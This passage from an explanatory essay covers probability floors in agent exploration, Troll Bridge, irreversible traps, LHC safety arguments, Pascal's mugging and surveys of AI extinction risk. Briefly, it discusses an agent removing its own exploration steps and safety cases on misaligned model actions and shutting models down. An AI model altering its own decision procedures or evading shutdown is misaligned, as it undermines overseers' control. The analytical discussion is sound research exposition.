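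In the limit, however, the rule holds for every sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The proof uses a trader with $1 who spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. After ten purchases, the trader has spent just under $1 and holds ten shares. If the price fell to zero, the trader would accumulate shares without limit. Every share might still pay $1, because nobody can ever refute the sentence, and such unlimited potential gains count as exploitation under the criterion. The price must therefore settle above zero, and a similar argument shows that it must settle below one.

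The minimum depends on the sentence's complexity κ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

limiting probability ≥ C × 2^(−κ).

The constant C is positive and the same for all sentences. The limiting probability is also at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ). Each extra bit of κ halves the guaranteed distance from 0 and 1, much as the earlier typing prior gave longer descriptions less weight. Even an infinite list of axioms gets a positive probability of all being true, provided the axioms are consistent and a computer can list them. If the market gave each axiom an independent 50% chance, that probability would be zero.

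This floor does not require any trader to intend it or any designer to choose its height. But it does not protect an agent's estimates of its own options. A computer can eventually settle a sentence like "The agent takes the $10 on day 500", so its price can go to zero. Conditional prices can also be erratic before the market has learned how sentences are related. In one example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price of a sentence on day 17 is 0.01, while the price of that sentence combined with another is 0.12. Dividing the second price by the first gives 1,200%, so their definition caps conditional probabilities at 100%.

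### How often to explore

The five-and-ten problem also arises for agents that use a logical inductor. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a market in which one trader starts with most of the money. The trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10, and these conditional bets are refunded if the agent takes the $5. The bets lower the market's estimate of the payoff from taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader then gets its money back and can do the same thing the next day.

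Whenever the agent explores by taking the $10 at random, the bets settle and the trader loses money. The question is how quickly the exploration rate can fall.

If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, the expected number of explorations is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. A rich enough trader can survive those losses and block a good action forever. A constant rate of 1% would bankrupt the trader, but the agent would waste 1% of its rounds forever. A rate of 1/n falls to zero while the expected number of explorations grows without limit, but the trader can bet only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the exploration probabilities again add up to 1. If the agent's most important decisions fall in those rounds, it can get all of them wrong.

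Any other simple schedule that falls to zero has the same weakness, since the trader can pick even sparser dates. Scott Garrabrant's solution is to explore separately for every set of dates that an efficient trader could pick out. Each set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to one. On the kth date in X, that set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, so the total in round n is

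Σ p(X)/k(X, n),

where the sum covers the sets that contain n, and k(X, n) is the position of n in X.

Suppose the set of all rounds has a weight of ½ and the powers of two have a weight of ¼. Round 1,024 is the tenth power of two, so these two sets contribute 0.5/1,024 + 0.25/10, or about 2.5%. In round 1,023 they contribute only 0.05%. Over all its rounds, a set X with weight p(X) contributes p(X) × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit, so a trader who bets against a good action in every round of the set eventually runs out of money. Each set's contribution per round still falls to zero, and because the weights add up to one, so does the total. In this scheme, called density-zero exploration, the share of rounds spent exploring approaches zero, but exploration never stops.

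| Probability of exploring in round n | Expected explorations over all rounds | Expected explorations on powers of two | Long-run share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1% | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1% |
| 1/n | Unlimited | 1 | 0 |
| Garrabrant's weighted sum | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 |

### Troll Bridge

Density-zero exploration deals with a hostile trader, but not with an environment that reacts to exploration. In the Troll Bridge decision problem, an agent gains 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays away. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10. Exploration counts as a dumb reason, and so does crossing because the agent's logic is inconsistent. The post *Troll Bridge* credits the results on this problem to Sam Eisenstat.

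The agent could cross safely by deciding that crossing is best. But suppose it has a proof that crossing leads to −10. If it crosses anyway, either it is exploring or its logic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if there is a proof that crossing is bad, crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing is bad, and it refuses to cross except when it explores.

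Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would give up a gain of 10 to avoid it, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. An agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and stop.

An agent without the chicken rule or exploration can convince itself not to take the $10, but an agent with them can convince itself not to cross the bridge. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* defends the refusal to cross, arguing that if crossing would show that the agent's logic is broken, it had better not cross. The reply is that a chess player considering a strange move should work out what it does on the board, without first assuming that anyone who makes it must be insane and will play badly from then on. This seems right, but it gives no method for calculating the consequences. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*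 proposes estimating counterfactuals separately from conditional probabilities, so that the two can differ in cases like Troll Bridge, but does not construct an agent that does so.

An ordinary ε-greedy learner, which proves nothing about itself, has a milder version of the problem. If its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high, it crosses deliberately and keeps gaining 10. If the estimate is low, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge explodes each time.

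### Predictors that cannot foresee exploration

Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when its policy is to take that action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. A single random theft may go unforeseen and look profitable, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

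*Two Major Obstacles* describes a version of the five-and-ten problem with this feature. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 times the probability a predictor assigned to it taking the $5. In 1% of rounds, the agent explores by taking the bill it normally leaves. The predictor knows the agent's habits but cannot tell when it will explore.

| The agent's habit | Payment for taking $5 | Payment for taking $10 |
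|---|---|---|
| Usually takes $5 | $104 | $109 |
| Usually takes $10 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent's habit, the $10 bill pays $5 more in any given round. The agent therefore learns to take it and earns about $11 a round, although a habit of taking the $5 bill would earn about $104. More exploration would not correct this, because each exploratory choice leaves the prediction unchanged. If the predictor could foresee exploration, the agent would see the prediction change along with its choice, which would solve the problem.

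*An environment for studying counterfactuals* considers having the agent explore at an early stage of its reasoning instead. But by a later stage, the agent knows what it will do, and the other actions have zero probability again. Commenters on that post disagree about whether exploration is a "hack". One points out that nearly all learning methods for repeated choices rely on it. Another replies that it makes sense to try an option to learn about it for next time, but not to explore in a one-off decision just to avoid dividing by zero. That distinction seems sound, because in the five-and-ten problem the agent already knows what each bill is worth, so a random choice teaches it nothing useful about their value.

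### Actions that cannot be undone

*Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 blog post, argues that exploration steps are unacceptable in the real world because some mistakes are permanent. Its examples include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random data.

A falling exploration rate does not solve this. If an agent takes a fatal action with probability 1/n in each round n from the second onward, its chance of surviving to the end of round N is

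½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (N−1)/N = 1/N.

After a million rounds, that is one in a million. If the agent instead explored with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, starting from the first round, it would have a 29% chance of surviving for ever, but a rich trader could block good actions for ever. Random exploration that is frequent enough to bankrupt every such trader is also certain to try a fatal action eventually.

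The post therefore proposes to drop exploration steps. An agent should try something new only when it expects the value of the information to outweigh the downsides, including the risk of permanent harm. The model for this is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

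In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that for any computable policy, however poor, they can construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. The prior puts a large weight on a "hell" environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

They choose a small number ε and give hell a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. As long as the agent follows the policy, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the probability of hell stays at 1/(1+ε). With ε = 0.01, this is 99%. If the highest possible value is 1, even a deviation that would otherwise earn the maximum then has an expected value of only 0.0099, so AIXI will stick to a policy worth 0.02 rather than try anything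 else. Yet this prior obeys Cromwell's rule, since every computable environment has a positive probability.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such a prior can keep AIXI repeating any one option or any loop of actions, as long as the expected reward is above zero. Forced exploration would make it try other actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis and so would sometimes act as if hell did not exist. But if hell did exist, that would be fatal, and the agent has no evidence either way.

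*Musings on Exploration* recommends that an agent let a human adviser choose when it suspects that an action might be an irreversible trap. The agent learns from these choices which actions are safe, and can eventually do better than the adviser. According to the post, most imaginary traps should be easy to rule out. A world in which one harmless-looking action leads to hell needs an extra law of nature, which makes it more complex and so less probable under a reasonable prior. A one-in-a-million chance of hell would reduce the expected value of a deviation by only a millionth. Real dangers also usually leave evidence elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show what a full arsenal would do.

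In a reply to the post, Kosoy argues that traps are a bigger problem than this suggests. A simple hypothesis might predict well for years and then, without warning, make manipulative predictions at a critical moment. Asking the adviser at exactly that moment would help. Kosoy adds that what counts as a trap depends on how the possibilities are divided. In one example, action A leads to heaven with a probability of 70% and otherwise to hell, while action B leads to either with a probability of 50%. A is clearly the better choice if this is treated as a single uncertain world, but either action could be a trap if it is divided into worlds where each action has a fixed result. No agent can be almost certain of avoiding every trap, so Kosoy's goal is an agent that acts as well as possible given its designers' own beliefs.

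Another commenter suggests that an agent could learn mostly from the explorations of similar but simpler agents, which it can simulate. Each agent would still have some chance of a fatal exploration, but few would make one. The post's author replies that the standard design never stops exploring anyway.

The post also predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration steps. Demski disputes this in a reply, arguing that an agent that recognised the value of these steps would keep them. The chicken rule does no harm if it is never triggered, and without it the agent might lose the ability to reason about alternatives. Demski thinks an agent might start with the chicken rule and use it to decide when to set the rule aside, as in the Troll Bridge problem, but gives no method for this.

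For actions with only short-term effects, density-zero exploration is the better floor, since it needs no adviser and its loss per round approaches zero. If an action could be fatal, asking someone who knows the danger is clearly better than trying it at random. The adviser is less help with an action that nobody has taken. *Musings on Exploration* mentions a particle accelerator powerful enough to make the vacuum of space collapse, and suggests testing the relevant physics at lower energies first. A human adviser would have to rely on the same tests.

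## The Large Hadron Collider: a minimum set by possible error in the argument

CERN, Europe's particle-physics laboratory, designed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Shortly before it started up in 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it, as Physics World reported. They feared that a collision might destroy the Earth by creating a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. Another imagined danger was a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would spread at the speed of light.

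Switching the LHC on could not serve as a test of its safety, but similar collisions already occurred in nature. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, a study commissioned by CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) compared the LHC with cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly hit the Earth from space. Each of the two largest detectors was due to record about 10¹⁷ collisions. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed, enough for about 100,000 LHC programmes. Including all the stars in the visible universe raises the total to about 10³¹ programmes.

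The comparison is imperfect because anything that a cosmic ray creates usually moves fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC's head-on collisions could create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore add further arguments about black holes. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they were stable and electrically charged, billions of them from cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun without visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

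The review found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who wrote it, mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The chance of a flaw

A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is then

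P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound contributes about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

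This is the mixture formula again, with the chance of a flaw in place of ε and the chance of disaster given a flaw in place of the reference distribution. Their product is the floor, and no calculation within the report can push the total below it. The correction matters only for very small estimates, since an estimate of 10% would barely change, and it nearly always raises them. An unknown error could mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion and can rise by far more.

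### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on error rates from several fields.

| Kind of error | Rate |
|---|---|
| Retractions of biomedical papers | 0.006% |
| The same, if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% (estimate) |
| Wrong doses in hospital drug charts | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
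| Spreadsheets with errors in audits | about 88% |

Physicists make serious errors too. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's designers overlooked the reactions of one form of lithium, and the explosion released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

However, most of the errors in the table, such as a wrongly rounded statistic, would not reverse a paper's conclusion. A flaw can mean any error, in which case flaws are common but seldom dangerous, or only an error that undermines the conclusion, in which case they are rarer. Either definition works if both factors in the second term use it. Combining the high rate of trivial errors with the danger from a fundamental one would overstate the risk.

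A 1999 analysis of an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York, put the chance that the collider would produce a dangerous strangelet at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound.

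*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identified a gap in the case for the collider's safety when the machine had been running for five years. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used evidence without this bias, such as the survival of the other planets. Vacuum decay would kill observers the moment they could see it, so for that case they used the Earth's late formation. They argued that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural events destroy a planet like ours at most about once in a billion years. Since an accelerator should be at least 1,000 times less likely to do so, they put its risk below 10⁻¹² per year.

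The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction was also fundamentally wrong. If disasters destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving any given period doesn't depend on when it formed, so the Earth's age is not evidence of that rate. This objection has less force against vacuum decay, which could also wipe out a region before its planets form. Kent's second objection, which applies to every case, is that on sufficiently cautious assumptions the Brookhaven physicists' own analysis supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000. That would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰.

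So safety arguments in this field contain flaws that experts miss, and one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. But none of these corrections revealed an actual danger, which is some evidence that the other factor, the chance of disaster given a flaw, is small.

### What the formula leaves open

Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flaw in the argument is the hardest factor to estimate, so they ask how small it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a total probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is as low as 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They call it "overly bold" to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

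But 0.15% may be far too high. Someone who learns that a safety argument is flawed is roughly back where they were before they read it. To fear the LHC's black holes, they would still have to believe that the LHC can make them, that they don't evaporate, that they lose their electric charge, and that they grow quickly inside the Earth but not inside dense stars. If each of these four had a 1% chance given the ones before it, the combined chance would be one in 100 million. That calculation might also be flawed, so the formula applies to it too. The formula combines the two factors but doesn't provide their values, and the result can vary enormously depending on them. The table assumes a claimed risk of one in a billion and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

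| Chance of disaster given a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Some tiny probabilities can be trusted. Ord and colleagues repeat a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody could run a lottery without correct probabilities below one in a million. Suppose a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning. If the draw is faulty, the fault is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other, so its chance is still about one in 100 million and the floor has no effect.

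A second, independent argument lowers the minimum. If two arguments for safety each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is one in a thousand, the minimum drops from one in a million to one in a billion. This is why Ord and colleagues praise the layered arguments about black holes, in which each layer matters only if the previous one fails. But arguments can share assumptions. If both rely on a theory that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them both, they fail together about once in 91,000 cases instead of once in a million.

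*Probing the Improbable* argues that even a 90% chance that it is itself wrong would change little. Giving 90% weight to the report's estimate of one in a billion and 10% to the corrected estimate of one in a million yields about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### The same floor for every claim

Giving every claim a probability of at least 0.1%, because any argument against it might be wrong, would be simpler, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims could then add up to more than 100%, as with the thousand numbered tickets. If 1,096 people each predict that the world will end on a different day in the next three years, the total is at least 109.6%.

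If the claims are not mutually exclusive, the probabilities don't contradict one another, but the forecasts are still absurd. If the floor gives each experiment a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth, 693,000 independent experiments would together have an even chance of destroying it.

Anyone who can invent large stakes can also exploit a floor. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised, a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. In a later version, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. If Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, far more than the wallet, so he hands it over.

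Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal offers a better defence by rating larger promises as less likely. This works if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, but a floor stops the probability from falling. If the wallet is worth ten happy days and the floor is one in a million, any promise above ten million days is enough to justify handing it over. Lowering the floor to one in a quadrillion only means that the mugger has to promise a billion times as much.

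The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which in its simplest form divides the probability of a claim by the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on the listener. The expected number of victims then stays the same however many the mugger names. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also lead people to dismiss claims that are probable enough to deserve attention. For example, thousands of lives may really depend on an engineer who finds a fault in a city's water supply.

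Ord and colleagues address a related worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel. This reply works less well against Pascal's mugger. Some other being might reward Pascal for refusing, but the mugger's promise is at least slight evidence that Pascal would be rewarded for paying, and with large enough stakes even a slight difference in probability settles the choice.

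### Rounding down to zero

The opposite policy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 dies within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that always maximising expected value will sometimes make people highly likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death, so they should discount very small probabilities to zero however large the stakes.

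Regulators use thresholds too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual as broadly acceptable. Aviation authorities require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that this figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate.

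These limits are small but nonzero. If each of 60 million people runs a one-in-a-million yearly risk, about 60 die each year, and the regulator has decided that preventing those deaths would cost too much. A threshold for individuals therefore can't simply be applied to the whole planet. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculated that consistency with radiation policy would require a yearly risk of destroying the Earth no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵, even with no value placed on future generations. With six billion people alive, that is an average of six millionths of a death per year.

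As a general rule, rounding down is inconsistent in several ways:

- **Repetition.** With Buffon's threshold, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death counts as zero. Someone who takes it 10,000 times has a 9.5% chance of dying.
- **Grouping.** In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket's chance of winning rounds to zero, although one of them is certain to win. The answer depends on whether one asks about single tickets or large batches.
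- **The cliff.** Reducing a risk from 1.1 to 0.9 in 10,000 counts as eliminating it, while reducing it from 0.9 in 10,000 to nothing counts as no improvement.

The policy also rules out too much. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) observes that it is hard to find a view that rejects long-shot efforts to protect humanity's future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

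There may be no rule without such problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. The problem arises from a chain of trades. Suppose you are sure of one more year of happy life, and someone offers to trade it for a 99% chance of ten years. Each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.99. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them you have a 1 in 23,000 chance of living for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly get nothing.

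Beckstead and Thomas call someone who approves of the whole exchange *reckless*. Someone who refuses at some point is *timid*, because they turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third possibility is to say that each trade is an improvement but the final prospect is no better than the first. This denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

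If stakes have no upper limit, a fixed probability floor leads to recklessness, because a large enough promised payoff will always determine the choice. Rounding small probabilities down to zero leads to timidity at the threshold, because no increase in a payoff can justify letting its probability fall from just above the threshold to just below it. The problems with one policy are therefore a poor argument for the other. Ord and colleagues' approach is more useful in practice because it involves examining how reliable a particular argument is and what would follow if it failed. It does not settle how to weigh a tiny risk of an enormous loss once someone has estimated that risk.

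### Safety arguments for AI systems

Work on AI safety now uses the same distinction between a claim and the argument for it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) separate any probability stated in the claim from the confidence that the argument supports the claim.

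They examine one part of an argument about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five more and switching the model off within another. Including the assumptions that link these steps to the evidence and the conclusion, seven things must all hold. If they are independent and equally likely, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires a confidence in each of

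0.95^(1/7) = 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

The calculation does not include the chance of harm if the argument fails. Suppose a complete safety case puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, people are 95% confident in it, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is 1%. The second term in Ord and colleagues' formula is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the claimed risk. Reducing that term to one in a million would require about 99.9986% confidence in each part of the argument, even if it had only seven parts.

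Multiplying confidences means that each extra claim lowers the total, even if it only states something the argument already assumed. A more thorough safety case can therefore look worse than a careless one. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim, such as those about black holes at the LHC, might raise confidence.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, combined evidence in this way when it reviewed a safety argument by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers intend. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several parts of the argument weak. It was more confident because the model had also been in public use for several weeks with no major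 incident. That evidence doesn't depend on the weak parts of the argument, but a few weeks of use can't rule out a rare disaster.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic argument, about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In the formula, this finding lowers P(A) but does not determine the risk if the argument fails. That risk is especially hard to estimate for AI because analysts have not thought of many of the possible disasters, as Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Dark Speculation* (2025).

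*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the Pascal's mugging objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are "very far from tiny". A floor of one in a million makes no difference to someone whose estimate is 5%.

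## Forecasts of AI-caused extinction: minimums created by the answer scale

Physicists could assess the risk from the Large Hadron Collider by comparing it with cosmic rays, but AI has no such natural record, so estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction come mostly from asking people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Such answers depend partly on the form of the question, and in one survey a different form lowered the typical answer by a factor of 600,000.

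That survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead, and the others were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made private forecasts, then debated them online and could revise them. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they tried bonuses for people who wrote persuasive arguments and predicted other participants' forecasts well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

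Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director gave the medians before and after. For AI-caused extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median went from 0.5% to 0.38% and the AI experts' from 6% to 3%.

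### Two answers from the same people

The institute also put similar questions to 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same people again and gave them a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

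| Group and format | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentages | 0.38% | 1% |
| Domain experts, percentages | 3% | 6% |
| Public, percentages | 2% | 5% |
| Public, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |

In a population of eight billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. The choice of estimate could determine whether a policy looks urgent or like a waste of money.

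Both of the public's figures for extinction from any cause are hard to believe as long-run rates. If the risk stayed constant, 5% by 2100 would mean humanity lasts another 1,500 years on average, while 1 in 15 million would mean 1.2 billion years. The 5% figure might still be right if this century is unusually dangerous, but 1 in 15 million requires great confidence that nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI will not kill everyone.

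The change had less effect on how respondents rated AI relative to other risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Respondents seem to have had some idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of the absolute probabilities.

### The format and the examples

The respondents could have written 0.0001% the first time, but people mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the numbers are large. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that risks below 1% need decimals when written as percentages, and suggests that frequencies may work better there. For someone who thinks in whole percentages, the smallest answer above zero is 1%, so the scale works like an unintended floor.

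Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan expressed optimism. Asked whether that meant zero, Khan said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

But the second survey could have pushed answers too low. It changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. Karger told Rodriguez that when the institute later removed the lowest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number still listed. They may have badly misjudged the risk, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". In the second case, 1 in 30 million is no more carefully considered than 2%.

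A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement proposed a way to separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. If the first group still gave tiny answers, the examples would be the cause, and if the second group did, the format would be.

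The "1 in X" format also has a known defect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers may think a 1 in 700 chance is larger than a 1 in 500 chance because 700 is the larger number. A few confused answers would hardly change a median, but the format is not a neutral standard for judging percentages.

When the interview appeared in September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees suggested in the comments on the announcement that the effect would be smaller for them, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the wording of a question can affect experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about future progress in two logically equivalent ways. Some gave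 the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two wordings produced different answers on every prediction question.

### Practising on known risks

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites work from the 1970s in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Asking about extinction in a survey may therefore lead respondents to overestimate its probability.

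Three remedies appear in the same paper. The first is to name a probability, such as 0.1%, and ask how extreme the death toll would have to be, instead of naming a toll and asking for its probability. The second is to break an event into steps. Few people have a feeling for 1 in 10,000, but it is the probability of four steps that each have a 10% chance given the earlier ones. A forecaster who leaves out other routes to the same disaster will then get too low a total. The third is to score forecasts by log loss.

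In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute said it wanted to find and test better ways to elicit low probabilities. By the time of the interview, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. It compares the accuracy of different question formats on events whose true rates are on record, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said that some formats were producing more accurate answers, but he gave no figures and warned that the result might not hold up.

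Karger demonstrated the method on Rodriguez, who guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Examples of rare events therefore do not always lower people's estimates. But this was one guess by one person, and accuracy about stings may not carry over to an event that has never happened.

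### Scoring small probabilities

Suppose two forecasters assess a long list of independent rare events. One gives each event a 0.1% chance, the other gives each a 0.01% chance, and one of them is right. A reasonable test is to side with the first forecaster if at least three of the events happen. The list needs about 6,300 events to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%, whichever forecaster is right. The tournament had 172 questions. Even if each had concerned an independent event with a 0.1% chance, there would have been an 84% chance that none happened.

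Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is based on squared error. If 0.1% is right, the forecaster who says 0.01% scores worse by an average of 0.0000008 per question. Over 6,300 questions, this adds up to 0.005, about as much as being seven percentage points off on a single question about an ordinary event. That would not noticeably affect anyone's rank in a tournament that mixes rare and ordinary events. With log loss, the total disadvantage is 8.8 nats.

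Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so forecasters have a reason to stay well above zero. Someone who believes that an event has a one-in-a-million chance still gets the best expected score by saying so. But saying 1 in 1,000 instead adds only 0.001 nats to the expected penalty, and it halves the penalty if the event happens, from 13.8 nats to 6.9. A cautious forecaster may accept the slightly worse expected score to protect their reputation.

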